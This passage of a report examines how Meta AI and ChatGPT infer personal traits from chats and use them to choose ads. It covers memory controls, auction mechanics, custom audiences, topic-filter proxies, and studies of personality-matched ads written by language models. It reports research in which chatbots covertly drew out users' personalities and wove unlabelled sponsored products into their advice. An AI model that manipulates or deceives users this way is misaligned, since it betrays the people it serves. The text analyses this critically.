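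The theory works less well where people have not yet settled on norms. Halfway through Monteiro and colleagues' survey, one participant asked what "third-party tools" were. Norms can also change to match what companies do, so that people come to expect advertising based on their chats just because companies have introduced it.

### Which inferences bothered people

In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, each of the 18 participants rated about twelve inferences, 215 in total. Participants picked half of these themselves, and the tool added others that it had scored as highly sensitive. On a five-point scale, participants' average ratings were 4.33 for how interested they were and 1.67 for how upset they were. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

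Some of this discomfort came from errors, with people rating an inference as inaccurate and uncomfortable in 22 cases. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. In another 15 cases the inference was accurate but unwelcome, such as one about a participant's legal records that related to gender identity. Better models would make fewer errors, but they could make more of these accurate but unwelcome inferences.

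Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. They rated their comfort at 1.74 out of 5 for these, compared with 3.17 for inferences they found intrusive but had expected. One woman did not dispute the inference that she might be socially isolated, but she had not realised that it could be drawn from her earlier conversations. This makes it doubtful that typing a message amounts to consent to everything a model can infer from it.

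Comfort also depended strongly on who would use the inference. Ratings were more than a point lower for advertisers than for the chatbot's provider. They were lowest for outside tools that act on the user's behalf, averaging 2.34. Participants were more comfortable with the provider using an inference if they considered it valuable for the system to know, but this made no difference for advertisers once the researchers controlled for the other ratings. Participants reasoned that they had accepted a trade with the provider and that advertisers were not part of it. Some feared that advertisers would exploit health problems or other vulnerabilities.

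Each question combined a recipient with a purpose, such as advertisers with relevant advertisements, so the study cannot separate dislike of advertisers from dislike of advertising. This distinction matters when the provider sells advertising and can use an inference without passing it on to advertisers. One participant found visible advertising less intrusive than a chatbot that changes how it talks to the user. Participants objected most to inferences about relationships and least to those about interests, while their reactions to inferences about personality traits varied without a clear pattern. The participants were mostly daily users who knew AI well, and other people may be less accepting.

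### Rewording questions before sending them

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool designed to keep personal details out of ChatGPT's memory. A language model controlled by the user or a trusted operator predicts what ChatGPT might save from a question and suggests a more general version. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The tool automates the kind of disguise that participants in Völkel and colleagues' study found too exhausting to keep up.

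The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 questions that had led to memories. They asked GPT-4o which version of each question was less tied to the user. It chose the reworded version in 94.4% of cases for a fine-tuned model and in every case for a model that had only been given examples in its instructions. These results show that the rewording made the questions less personal, but not that it would stop ChatGPT from saving memories or a model from drawing the same inferences. A question about quitting cannabis suggests a cannabis user even without the word "I", and a month of questions about declining invitations would still form a pattern in Nora's account.

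Two of the researchers judged that the answers remained as useful for 87% of the fine-tuned model's rewordings and 91% of the other model's, so about one in ten rewordings made the answer less useful. The loss would probably be greatest when the personal details matter most, such as when someone describes their own symptoms. The models also ran on a research institute's servers, so a user would need a powerful computer or would have to trust another operator with the original question.

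### What deleting a memory removes

Suppose Nora wants ChatGPT to stop treating her as someone who avoids company. According to OpenAI, deleting the chat about the party may not delete a note saved from it, and deleting the note leaves the chat. She has to delete both and remove the information from the memory summary, her files and any connected apps. "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT refer to something less often. If she turns memory off, her old chats remain, and ChatGPT may draw new memories from them if she turns memory back on. A temporary chat creates no memories unless she saves it, but she has to start one before typing.

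These controls work reasonably well for facts, such as a wrong city or an old job, which Nora can find and correct. Conclusions are harder to remove because she can only correct what she can see. The summary may leave out details, and the list of sources under an answer may be incomplete. If the model infers each time from the party, the cabins and the quiet dinners that she prefers to be alone, there is no entry to delete. She would have to remove all the evidence, including chats she may want to keep.

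GUM gives users more control by storing each proposition with its reasoning and supporting records, and letting users edit or delete any of them. Monteiro and colleagues would go further by letting users accept or reject an inference when the system forms it, correct it or let it expire later, and approve each recipient and purpose before the inference leaves the platform. But the team's tool drew 411 inferences from an average participant's recent chats, and reviewing them at ten seconds each would take more than an hour.

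A general rule, such as "use no inferences about me for advertising", would require only one decision from the user and would match participants' reluctance to let advertisers use inferences. It would protect Nora only if the company also applied it to inferences it never displays.

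## Advertisements chosen from conversations: Meta AI and ChatGPT

Meta and OpenAI now choose advertisements partly based on what people tell their chatbots. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has used conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, for this purpose since 16 December 2025. OpenAI began to show advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. Both companies restrict advertising around topics such as health and politics. Neither company's published list of restricted topics includes personality, but there is also no evidence that either company sells advertisers an audience defined by a personality type, such as introverts. For Nora, it matters whether the systems can find such an audience even if nobody specifies the trait.

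### Meta's change of December 2025

Meta (2025) announced that it would also use people's text and voice conversations with its AI features, in addition to what they post and Like, to choose which posts, reels and advertisements to show them. In Meta's example, a user chats with Meta AI about hiking. Meta learns that they are interested in it and may then show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for hiking boots. This is personalized advertising based on an interest, and Meta does not mention estimating anyone's temperament.

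Meta compares such a chat to Liking a page about hiking, but a chat can contain much more than a Like. Nora might tell Meta AI, for example, that she wants a trail where she won't meet anybody. How much Meta could learn about personality probably depends on how people use the assistant, since the plain assistant in Peters and colleagues' experiment drew out far less than the covert interviewer.

Meta can also receive information about people who never use the assistant. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* says the revised privacy policy covers users' prompts, the replies, the actions users request, their feedback, and what other people tell Meta AI about them. If Nora's brother pastes her message about the party into Meta AI and asks how to change her mind, Meta gets a message she meant only for him. It is unclear whether Meta would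 use it to choose Nora's advertisements.

Meta started notifying users through its apps and by email on 7 October 2025, ten weeks before the change. It pointed them to Ads Preferences and other controls over what they see, but offered no setting to stop it from using AI conversations to choose ads. According to *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025), people could avoid this only by not using Meta AI, although Meta would not use conversations from before 16 December. People can partly limit this use by leaving WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, where they can link their Meta accounts. Meta then does not use their Meta AI chats on WhatsApp to personalize their other accounts.

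Meta's ten weeks' notice can make consent informed for people who read it, but not free, because the only way to refuse is to stop using Meta AI. Some people who kept using it accepted the change, some missed the notice, and some disliked the change but not enough to leave. Continued use is therefore poor evidence that a person agreed.

Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and did not name the exceptions. Press reports at the time listed them as the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Meta wrote that it hoped to extend the change everywhere soon.

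Thirty-six groups objected to the plan in a 2025 letter to the FTC, citing the agency's 2020 privacy order against Facebook. The order gives them grounds to ask whether Meta properly reviewed the privacy risks and described the change honestly, but it does not forbid the practice. It is unclear whether the FTC has acted on the letter.

### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that labelled advertisements may appear below ChatGPT's answers for adults on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan. OpenAI keeps the advertisements separate from the answers and states that they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that, by 21 October 2026, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and OpenAI offered the service in 89 countries.

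Suppose Nora asks ChatGPT for ideas for a long weekend. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the advertising system turns the context of her conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and uses them to search for advertisements that might fit. A language model trained further for the task interprets the chat and proposes candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the model takes into account intent over several turns, not just the latest message.

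The system then checks each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, and removes duplicates and advertisements that break its rules or exceed their budgets. An auction determines which advertisement appears and what the advertiser pays. A final check can suppress an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late.

Advertisers cannot see the search queries the system writes. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no plans to tell them which prompts led to their advertisements either. This protects Nora, because a cabin company never learns what she asked, but it also prevents anyone outside OpenAI from checking whether a query describes a topic or a person. "Forest cabin for one" and "holiday for someone who avoids groups" could both retrieve the same cabin, but the second contains a conclusion about Nora.

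Advertisers provide "context hints", short phrases that help determine when an advertisement is relevant. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* recommends describing the product, whom it helps or when it is useful, and gives the example "cushioned everyday running shoes for beginners training for their first 5K". A cabin company could write "quiet cabins for people who find group holidays tiring". This hint could steer the advertisement towards conversations in which people sound introverted, although OpenAI treats hints as guidance and doesn't guarantee that an advertisement will reach particular conversations or audiences.

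### Bids and personalization

Each advertiser also sets a maximum bid. For campaigns that pay by the click, OpenAI's introduction for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, recommends starting at $3 to $5. It describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual version of such an auction, the highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up:

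score = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

The following invented figures show how Nora's earlier chats could change the result:

| Advertisement | Bid per click | Relevance, current chat only | Score | Relevance, with past chats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet cabin | $3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Party hostel | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If the system uses only the current chat, the hostel wins and pays 1.8 / 0.4 = $4.50 per click. If it also uses the details about the birthday party and the holidays without group activities, the cabin wins and pays 2.0 / 0.9 = $2.22 per click. In the second case, Nora's temperament has affected which advertisement she sees, although no advertiser asked for introverts and the system stored no personality score.

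When ad personalization is off, OpenAI's system chooses advertisements using the current chat and basic context such as general location and language. When it is on, the system can also use past chats, memory and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. OpenAI also lists ChatGPT's personalized replies among these extra signals, and a reply can carry old information into a new chat. If ChatGPT has stored a user's preference for quiet dinners and recommends a small restaurant, its answer reveals a preference that the user didn't mention in that chat. OpenAI does not explain how the system ignores such replies when personalization is off.

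Advertisers can also set the system to find people likely to buy rather than click. If people who avoid groups book more cabins, the system could learn to show them the cabin advertisement, just as recommenders can pick up attributes that nobody named. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that its system does this for personality, but the documented signals and goals make it feasible, and ordinary sales figures would not reveal it.

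Advertisements can also be chosen using data from outside the conversation. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, examines OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union and finds that advertisers and data partners send OpenAI information such as people's purchases. OpenAI uses it partly to make advertisements more relevant to Free and Go users. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that a chatbot can use such data when a conversation has no commercial content. A chat about a poem could then lead to an advertisement for something the user viewed on a shop's website.

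OpenAI has published some encouraging results, but they don't show what personalization adds. *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* reports that one online retailer earned three times what it spent on advertising over 28 days. There was no comparison group that saw no advertisements, so the result doesn't show how many of those sales would have happened anyway. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the early test had no effect on measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed advertisements. But users who don't dismiss an advertisement may be ignoring it, and they may not know which past chats helped to select it.

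### Uploaded customer lists

OpenAI's *Creating campaigns for ChatGPT Ads* describes settings that let advertisers choose countries, smaller areas such as cities or postal codes, and devices. The settings include no personality option, but advertisers can also upload a "custom audience", a list of current or prospective customers.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains how OpenAI matches an advertiser's list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers to ChatGPT accounts. The advertiser can then show a campaign only to these people, exclude them from it, or multiply its bid for them by 0.1 to 10. Lists with fewer than 25,000 matched users can only be used for exclusion. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* explains that targeting a small list would concentrate a campaign on a few identifiable people,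 whereas excluding a small list would not.

The minimum of 25,000 makes it harder to single out one person, but it does not prevent targeting by trait, because groups of people with similar personalities are far larger than that. A travel company that had scored a million customers from their purchases could upload the 300,000 it considered least extraverted. OpenAI would receive only their addresses and could not tell what they had in common. There is no known case of this, but a company willing to score its customers could do it with the documented tools.

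It is also unclear how small an audience can become when an advertiser combines a list with a postal code. OpenAI applies the minimum again after exclusions, but does not describe a similar check after an advertiser narrows a campaign's location.

*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, October 2026) describes two advertisements that the news site 404 Media ran in ChatGPT to examine the system. Both carried a warning that ChatGPT wasn't private and a link to the site's article about contractors who read users' chats. The site's context hint included "people searching for topics that discuss privacy" and people asking about current technology, so an advertiser can describe people as well as products in a hint. It is unclear from these campaigns how closely the system followed the description, because advertisers get no record of the conversations in which their advertisements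 appear.

Cox also examined the upload tool and argued that many users probably don't know advertisers can target them by email address or phone number. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that being on an uploaded list does not by itself cause an advertisement to appear, and that OpenAI usually deletes the files within 24 hours. Cox asked whether OpenAI scrambles plain addresses when advertisers upload them, as other advertising systems do, but did not get an answer. He also noted that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in the industry. ChatGPT is new in combining it with prompts that people may assume are private.

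### What advertisers receive

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an advertisement, clicked on it or made a purchase. OpenAI does not give them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations, and promises never to sell them users' data. These are substantial protections. In the Cambridge Analytica case, by contrast, an outside company obtained users' data and kept copies that Facebook could not retrieve.

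An advertiser can still learn something about a user who clicks. OpenAI lets advertisers add fixed tracking labels to their links. The cabin company could run one advertisement with a hint about people who find groups tiring and another with a hint about groups of friends, and give each link its own label. If Nora clicks on the first and books under her name, the company can record that she probably prefers quiet holidays. Matz and colleagues described the same technique for Facebook Likes in 2017. It would be less reliable in ChatGPT, because the system does not have to follow the hints.

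In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are business-sponsored chatbots that users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. OpenAI's help page for users states that an advertiser sees the messages people send it through an advertisement, but no others. A sponsored chatbot could still collect a lot of information about users by asking friendly questions like those the covert interviewer asked in the 2024 experiment. OpenAI has not reported that any sponsored agent assesses personality.

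MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also change headlines, resize images and translate text to make an advertisement more relevant. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* (2026) reports that these changes are on by default for advertisers. If the system wrote different headlines for different users, it could produce trait-matched messages that no advertiser had written. It is not known whether it does this.

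### Defaults and controls by region

Whether ChatGPT uses past chats for advertising depends on the country and the user's settings. In the United States, personalization appears to be on by default, although OpenAI does not state this on its help page. OpenAI's launch post described past chats and earlier ad interactions as part of how the test worked. According to the help page, users can turn personalization off, and a screenshot there shows the switches for personalization and for past chats and memory turned on. This evidence does not prove what a new user's settings are.

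ChatGPT started showing advertisements in Brazil in August 2026. *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização* (Teixeira, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses chat history to personalize them. The default there is also unclear.

Reports seem to conflict on whether OpenAI uses past chats to select advertisements in Europe. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on 31 August, says that OpenAI uses the current conversation and not past chats or memories. Cornelißen objected the same day that this is true only of generic advertisements. For these, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require consent. OpenAI's policy also allows personalized advertisements to use past chats, but only with the user's consent.

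Both accounts fit OpenAI's help pages, which state that personalized advertisements are not yet available in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) or in Switzerland. In autumn 2026, OpenAI was still advising advertisers not to use custom audiences there. The policy therefore describes an option that Europeans will have to switch on once OpenAI introduces it. As far as the available evidence shows, this is the position in December 2026:

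| Service and region | What can inform advertisements | User's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, most regions | Conversations with the assistant, except on excluded topics | No opt-out except not using Meta AI |
| ChatGPT, United States | Current chat; past chats and memory if personalization is on | Can switch personalization off; apparently on by default |
| ChatGPT, Brazil | Current chat; past chats if personalization is on | Can switch personalization off; default unclear |
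| ChatGPT, European Economic Area and Switzerland | Current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Personalization not yet available; will require consent |

ChatGPT users with access to the ad controls can switch off all personalization or only the use of past chats and memory. They can also see which advertisements they have viewed and which topics the system uses to choose new ones. If they delete this data, OpenAI removes it from its servers within 30 days. A menu on each advertisement explains why it appeared. Temporary Chats contain no advertisements.

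These controls let Nora find "camping" on her list of topics and delete it. They may not help with a conclusion such as "prefers to be alone", which the system may never list as a topic. Switching off past chats and memory protects her better, because the system then no longer uses them to choose ads. It still uses the current chat, though, and one long conversation about a difficult party may be enough to suggest that she prefers to be alone.

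Free users can also avoid advertisements by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation and deep research. Go users have to switch to the Free plan for this option or upgrade to Plus or Pro, which have no advertisements. People can therefore refuse advertising and still use ChatGPT if they pay or accept a more limited service. Meta AI's users had no comparable choice. The weakness in ChatGPT's arrangement is the apparent default in the United States, because a user who never opens the settings has not agreed to anything specific.

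### What the excluded topics cover

Meta does not choose advertisements from conversations about health, politics, religion or philosophy, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, or trade union membership. This is close to the European list of special-category data. OpenAI's list is shorter, and its rule is about where advertisements appear. They cannot appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics.

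OpenAI's rule covers where an advertisement appears, not what information is used to choose it. If Nora discusses her anxiety with ChatGPT, she should see no advertisement below the answer. If she asks about holidays a week later with personalization on, the system may use her past chats and memory to choose an advertisement. OpenAI does not say on its user help page whether it first removes sensitive chats. It promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but its own system could use that information without passing it on. This matters because Dash and colleagues found health information in many donors' stored memories.

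For advertisers, the rule mainly prevents embarrassment. AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were* quotes an advertising executive whose only assurance about placement was the promise to avoid highly sensitive topics. Keeping a holiday advertisement away from a conversation about depression protects the advertiser's reputation and spares the user a tasteless interruption, regardless of what the system stores afterwards.

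### Whether topic filters stop proxies

A filter that works perfectly on explicit statements can still let proxies through. Suppose that 5% of 100,000 users have asthma, and that 40% of them ask a chatbot about bedding that keeps out dust, compared with 2% of everyone else:

- with asthma: 5,000 × 0.40 = 2,000 people
- without asthma: 95,000 × 0.02 = 1,900 people

An advertiser who reaches everyone in this group reaches 3,900 people, of whom 2,000 (51%) have asthma, about ten times the share among all users. The result would be the same even if the filter had removed every conversation that mentions asthma. A stricter filter might also treat dusty bedding as a health topic, but it would then block advertisements to the 1,900 people without asthma, who may only want clean sheets.

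The figures are invented, but real data can show the same pattern. Kosinski and colleagues' model inferred sexual orientation mainly from ordinary pages such as "Britney Spears". Meta's promise to exclude sexual orientation covers only the topic of a conversation, so Meta would not break it by inferring sexual orientation from a conversation about pop music. Meta has not disclosed whether its system picks up such patterns from AI chats.

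Adding personality to the lists would help little. A filter can recognise many conversations about health because they mention symptoms, drugs or doctors. Introversion has no comparable vocabulary, and signs of it can appear when somebody plans a holiday, declines an invitation or chooses a desk. A filter strict enough to remove all of these would leave almost no conversations to use for advertising. A rule would have to restrict what the system may infer from conversations or how it may use those inferences, and outsiders would need a way to check that the company followed it.

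Supporters of the current systems can point out that the most revealing information these systems hold stays inside the platform. OpenAI's launch post promises "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", one of which is a minimum list size. Both companies' public examples involve interests rather than temperament, such as hiking boots for hikers and meal kits for people looking up recipes. This kind of contextual advertising doesn't require inferring what kind of person the user is. According to an OpenAI spokesperson quoted by AdExchanger, ChatGPT has no fixed number of advertisements to show and displays them only when they are relevant, so people who mostly have personal conversations may see few or none.

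Critics are more worried about where the business will go. Zach Edwards, who researches online advertising, told Cox that OpenAI was "boiling the frog" and hoping that users would not notice the effects on their privacy. Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads* notes that the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned and criticised the company in a New York Times essay. Neither critic provides evidence of personality targeting, but OpenAI's own advertising gives some support to the concern about incentives. Its page for businesses promotes ChatGPT as a place where "people share richer context", which makes advertising more personalized. OpenAI therefore has more to offer advertisers when users confide more, even if it never shows advertisers the conversations.

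OpenAI already infers at least one attribute that users have not stated. To avoid showing advertisements to children, it predicts whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times when they use ChatGPT, their habits over time and the general topics they discuss. This inference protects users, but it also shows that a company can use an estimate of a personal attribute in its advertising system without offering that estimate to advertisers.

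## Trait-matched messages written by language models, and whether disclosure protects users

A company that has estimated a person's extraversion still needs an advertisement to suit the estimate. Designers wrote the beauty advertisements for the 2017 Facebook campaign by hand. A language model can now write a version for every trait, or for every customer, within seconds. Suppose a company gives a model this description of a product:

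"Spanish app. Ten-minute lessons with recorded dialogues. Optional live group classes. $8 a month."

The company asks for one advertisement for "someone who is reserved and quiet" and another for "someone who is outgoing and enthusiastic". The model might write:

- for introverts: "Ten quiet minutes of Spanish a day, at your own pace. Live classes only if you want them. $8 a month."
- for extraverts: "Don't just study Spanish, speak it! Join a live class, swap stories and meet people. $8 a month."

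Both versions are true, and the app and price are the same. If Nora prefers the first, the company may still have gained nothing by estimating her personality. She may just dislike the second, and a general line such as "Speak Spanish by summer" might appeal to her as much as the first. Comparing matched with mismatched wording, as the 2017 beauty campaign did, cannot rule this out. Only comparing matched wording with a good general message tests whether an advertiser benefits from knowing someone's personality.

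### How people rated matched advertisements

In 2024, Matz and colleagues published tests of two early models, GPT-3 and ChatGPT. GPT-3 first wrote iPhone advertisements from short prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet". Participants saw the versions for introverts and extraverts together and rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale. They made similar comparisons for three other traits, then completed a 30-statement version of Soto and John's personality questionnaire. The researchers left out neuroticism because messages for calm people also appeal to anxious people. They later repeated the test with more participants, and then with ChatGPT's advertisements for Nike sneakers.

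| Advertisements | People | Extraversion | Openness | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, first study | 120 | 0.40* | 0.36* | 0.29* | −0.17 |
| iPhone, second study | 471 | 0.29* | 0.16* | 0.20* | 0.00 |
| Nike sneakers | 192 | 0.19* | 0.19* | 0.08 | 0.00 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The 0.40 means that people one standard deviation more extraverted leaned 0.40 standard deviations further towards the extraverted advertisement, after the researchers controlled for other traits and background. Matching worked every time for extraversion and openness, but never for agreeableness.

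The researchers then asked 192 people how much they would pay for the phone, from $1 to $1,000, after reading each of four advertisements, each suited to people high in a different trait. They used each person's prices after the other three advertisements to predict the price after the one for extraverts. For each standard deviation of extraversion, people offered $33 more than predicted. The figure for openness was $19, which could be due to chance. The study included no advertisement for introverts, so it doesn't show that Nora would pay more after reading one.

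The $33 also depends on questionnaire scores. A company that uses inferred scores would see a smaller difference, because some of the people it ranks as extraverted are not. If the errors are unrelated to how people react to the advertisement, the difference shrinks in proportion to the correlation r between inferred and questionnaire scores:

extra payment per standard deviation of inferred extraversion = r × $33

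With the covert interviewer's average correlation of 0.44, this gives about $15. With the plain assistant's 0.12, it gives about $4.

People who read several versions of an advertisement can compare them, but a customer normally sees only one. Matz and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered study in which each of 320 people saw either the introverted or the extraverted iPhone advertisement. People still rated the advertisement as more effective when it matched their personality (coefficient 0.25), but matching had no statistically significant effect on the price they would pay (0.04). Extraverts offered more for the phone whichever advertisement they saw.

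In their last study, Matz and colleagues compared personality-matched advertisements with general ones. They invited back 297 people whose questionnaire scores they already had, and had ChatGPT write an advertisement for the trait on which each person was furthest from average. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw their personalized version offered $117 more than people who first saw a general one, though the true difference could be anywhere from a few dollars to more than $200. For sneakers, the difference was $5 and not significant, perhaps because a shoe has fewer aspects to emphasise than a trip. The published examples of personalized Rome advertisements are also longer and more detailed than the general one, which could account for some of the difference.

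### Human writers and general appeals

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write personality-targeted ads as well as people. GPT-3.5 wrote two one-line ads for an invented phone, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism. The human-written versions came from earlier research. When 400 people picked their favourite of the four, 51.1% chose one of the model's ads and 48.9% chose a human-written one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These figures include all participants regardless of personality, so they compare the model with human writers but do not test whether people prefer ads matched to their own traits.

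The researchers tested matching separately, and it worked only for openness. They did not test extraversion. After reading the model's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for other people. People high in neuroticism rated theirs lower than others did after reading the neuroticism advertisement, at 3.77 compared with 4.15, although this could also be chance. The researchers suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an advertisement touches on their worries.

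In a second study, Meguellati and colleagues tested advertisements based on general appeals instead of personality. Each of 800 people chose between an advertisement made by people and one made with AI, and 59.1% preferred the AI version. That preference was strongest when the advertisements appealed to authority (63.0%) or to what other people buy (62.5%). When they appealed to scarcity, such as a limited offer, people chose the two versions about equally often.

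The two studies do not show that general appeals work better than trait matching, because nobody chose between a matched advertisement and a general one. The second study also used newer models, including GPT-5, and added pictures, so the wording was not the only difference between the studies. It tested only one pair of advertisements for each appeal, but its result suggests that an advertiser can gain from AI without knowing anything about the reader's personality.

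### What personalization adds to a good message

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured how far each advertisement was from each reader's level of openness:

mismatch = |reader's openness − advertisement's openness|

Mismatch is the difference between a reader's openness and an advertisement's, both measured in standard deviations from the average. A language model estimated the advertisement's openness from its text. A reader one standard deviation above average and an advertisement one below have a mismatch of 2. With real political advertisements from Facebook, each unit of mismatch lowered persuasiveness ratings by 0.07 or 0.08 points on a five-point scale. When ChatGPT had reworded the advertisements for people high or low in openness, each unit lowered ratings by 0.03 points, so a mismatch of 2 would lower a rating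 by 0.06. With GPT-3's versions, the drop was 0.01 points per unit and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Simchon and colleagues argue that such small effects could matter in elections. In their simulation, changing from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded an estimated 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. They counted a person as persuaded when that person's rating of the advertisement crossed the midpoint of the scale, and they did not measure votes. They also again compared matched messages with messages that suit the reader less well, not with the best general message.

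*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change their minds. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on such information together with age, gender and party. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. By comparison, a model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60.

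These models were not given information about personality, so a trait score might add more or less. The models without extra information could still respond to what people wrote during the conversation, which is itself a kind of personalization. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a stored profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person. A profile might add more to a fixed advertisement, which cannot adapt.

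Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested fixed messages with real money. Participants could keep a bonus of ten cents or divide it among themselves and six cancer charities. Each charity had a short post, written by a person or by GPT-4.5, which was either general, suited to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or suited to a very different kind of person. In the first experiment, with 658 people, accurate personalization had no significant advantage over the general post, while posts for the wrong kind of person raised less. In the second, with 642 people, the results were:

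| Type of post | Average share of the bonus donated |
|---|---|
| Personalized | 13.7% |
| General | 11.1% |
| Personalized for the wrong kind of person | 11.0% |

Personalized posts raised 23% more than general ones, or about a quarter of a cent more per post. The loss from wrong personalization in the first experiment matters when traits are inferred, because some inferences will be wrong. About one in six people flagged as introverts from the covert interviewer's scores would be in the most extraverted third of the population. A company that sent everyone flagged the version meant for introverts could lose on these people some of what it gained from the rest.

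Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of how readers' bodily reactions can shape an AI's persuasion, cites large studies that found little benefit from microtargeting over strong general prompts. It also cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Much of the debate rests on few experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study among those it reviewed that explicitly personalized a model's messages. None of the experiments described here used the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably write better personality-matched messages, but they also write better general ones. Knowing a user's personality would become more valuable to an advertiser only if the gap between the two widened.

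### Ratings and purchases

Most of this evidence comes from people who were paid to read and rate a message. Someone scrolling past an advertisement may not read it, and someone who finds it convincing may lack the money, not need the product, or already prefer another brand. The prices people say they would pay are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but nobody in the studies by Matz and colleagues had to buy the phone.

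In the donation experiments, participants' ratings of a post's persuasiveness were only loosely related to how much they donated to that charity. The correlation was 0.34 in one experiment and 0.38 in the other, so ratings accounted for only 12% to 14% of the variation in donations. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's personalized and general posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), but personalized posts raised more money when human and AI writers were analysed together. In the iPhone study where each person saw one version, matching raised the ratings but had no detectable effect on the price.

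A correlation between ratings and purchases can also mislead an advertiser who wants to choose between two messages. If phone enthusiasts rate every phone advertisement highly and buy many phones, while everyone else does neither, ratings will predict who buys but not which advertisement sells more. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, describe a long dispute about this problem. In defence of ratings, they cite research showing that anti-vaping messages people at first found more persuasive later left them less susceptible to vaping.

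Clicks are an imperfect measure of an advertisement's effect on sales. In the 2017 beauty campaign, matched and mismatched advertisements had about the same click rate but different sales. Users' feelings about a chatbot are also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments on charitable giving that varied a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality. These changes affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

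### Advertisements inside a chatbot's answers

A language model can also place an advertisement within its advice. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built such a chatbot in *GenAI Advertising*. For each request, a language model identified the topic and estimated the user's demographics, interests and personality from the chat. The system then picked a product at random from ten that fitted the topic, and the chatbot worked it into its answer. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might read a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app.

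The researchers told the 179 Americans they recruited that the study was about the chatbot's personality. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. One group's chatbot showed no advertisements, another's showed unlabelled ones, and a third's showed advertisements in answers that carried a small "Sponsored" link to an explanation. Each group had about 60 people, half using GPT-3.5 and half the stronger GPT-4o.

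About half the people in the labelled group did not notice the advertising. A presentation of the published version, *Ads That Talk Back*, reports that 51.7% noticed the label and only two people clicked on it. In the unlabelled groups, many participants noticed brand names but assumed the chatbot had chosen them because they were popular. Some thought the links were references that made the answer more credible.

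The label reduced trust. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot as most credible and helpful when it showed unlabelled advertisements, less so when the advertisements were labelled, and least when there were none. When the researchers later asked directly about advertising in chatbots, many participants called it manipulative, intrusive or biased. Their low opinion of the practice therefore did little to protect them while they were using the chatbot.

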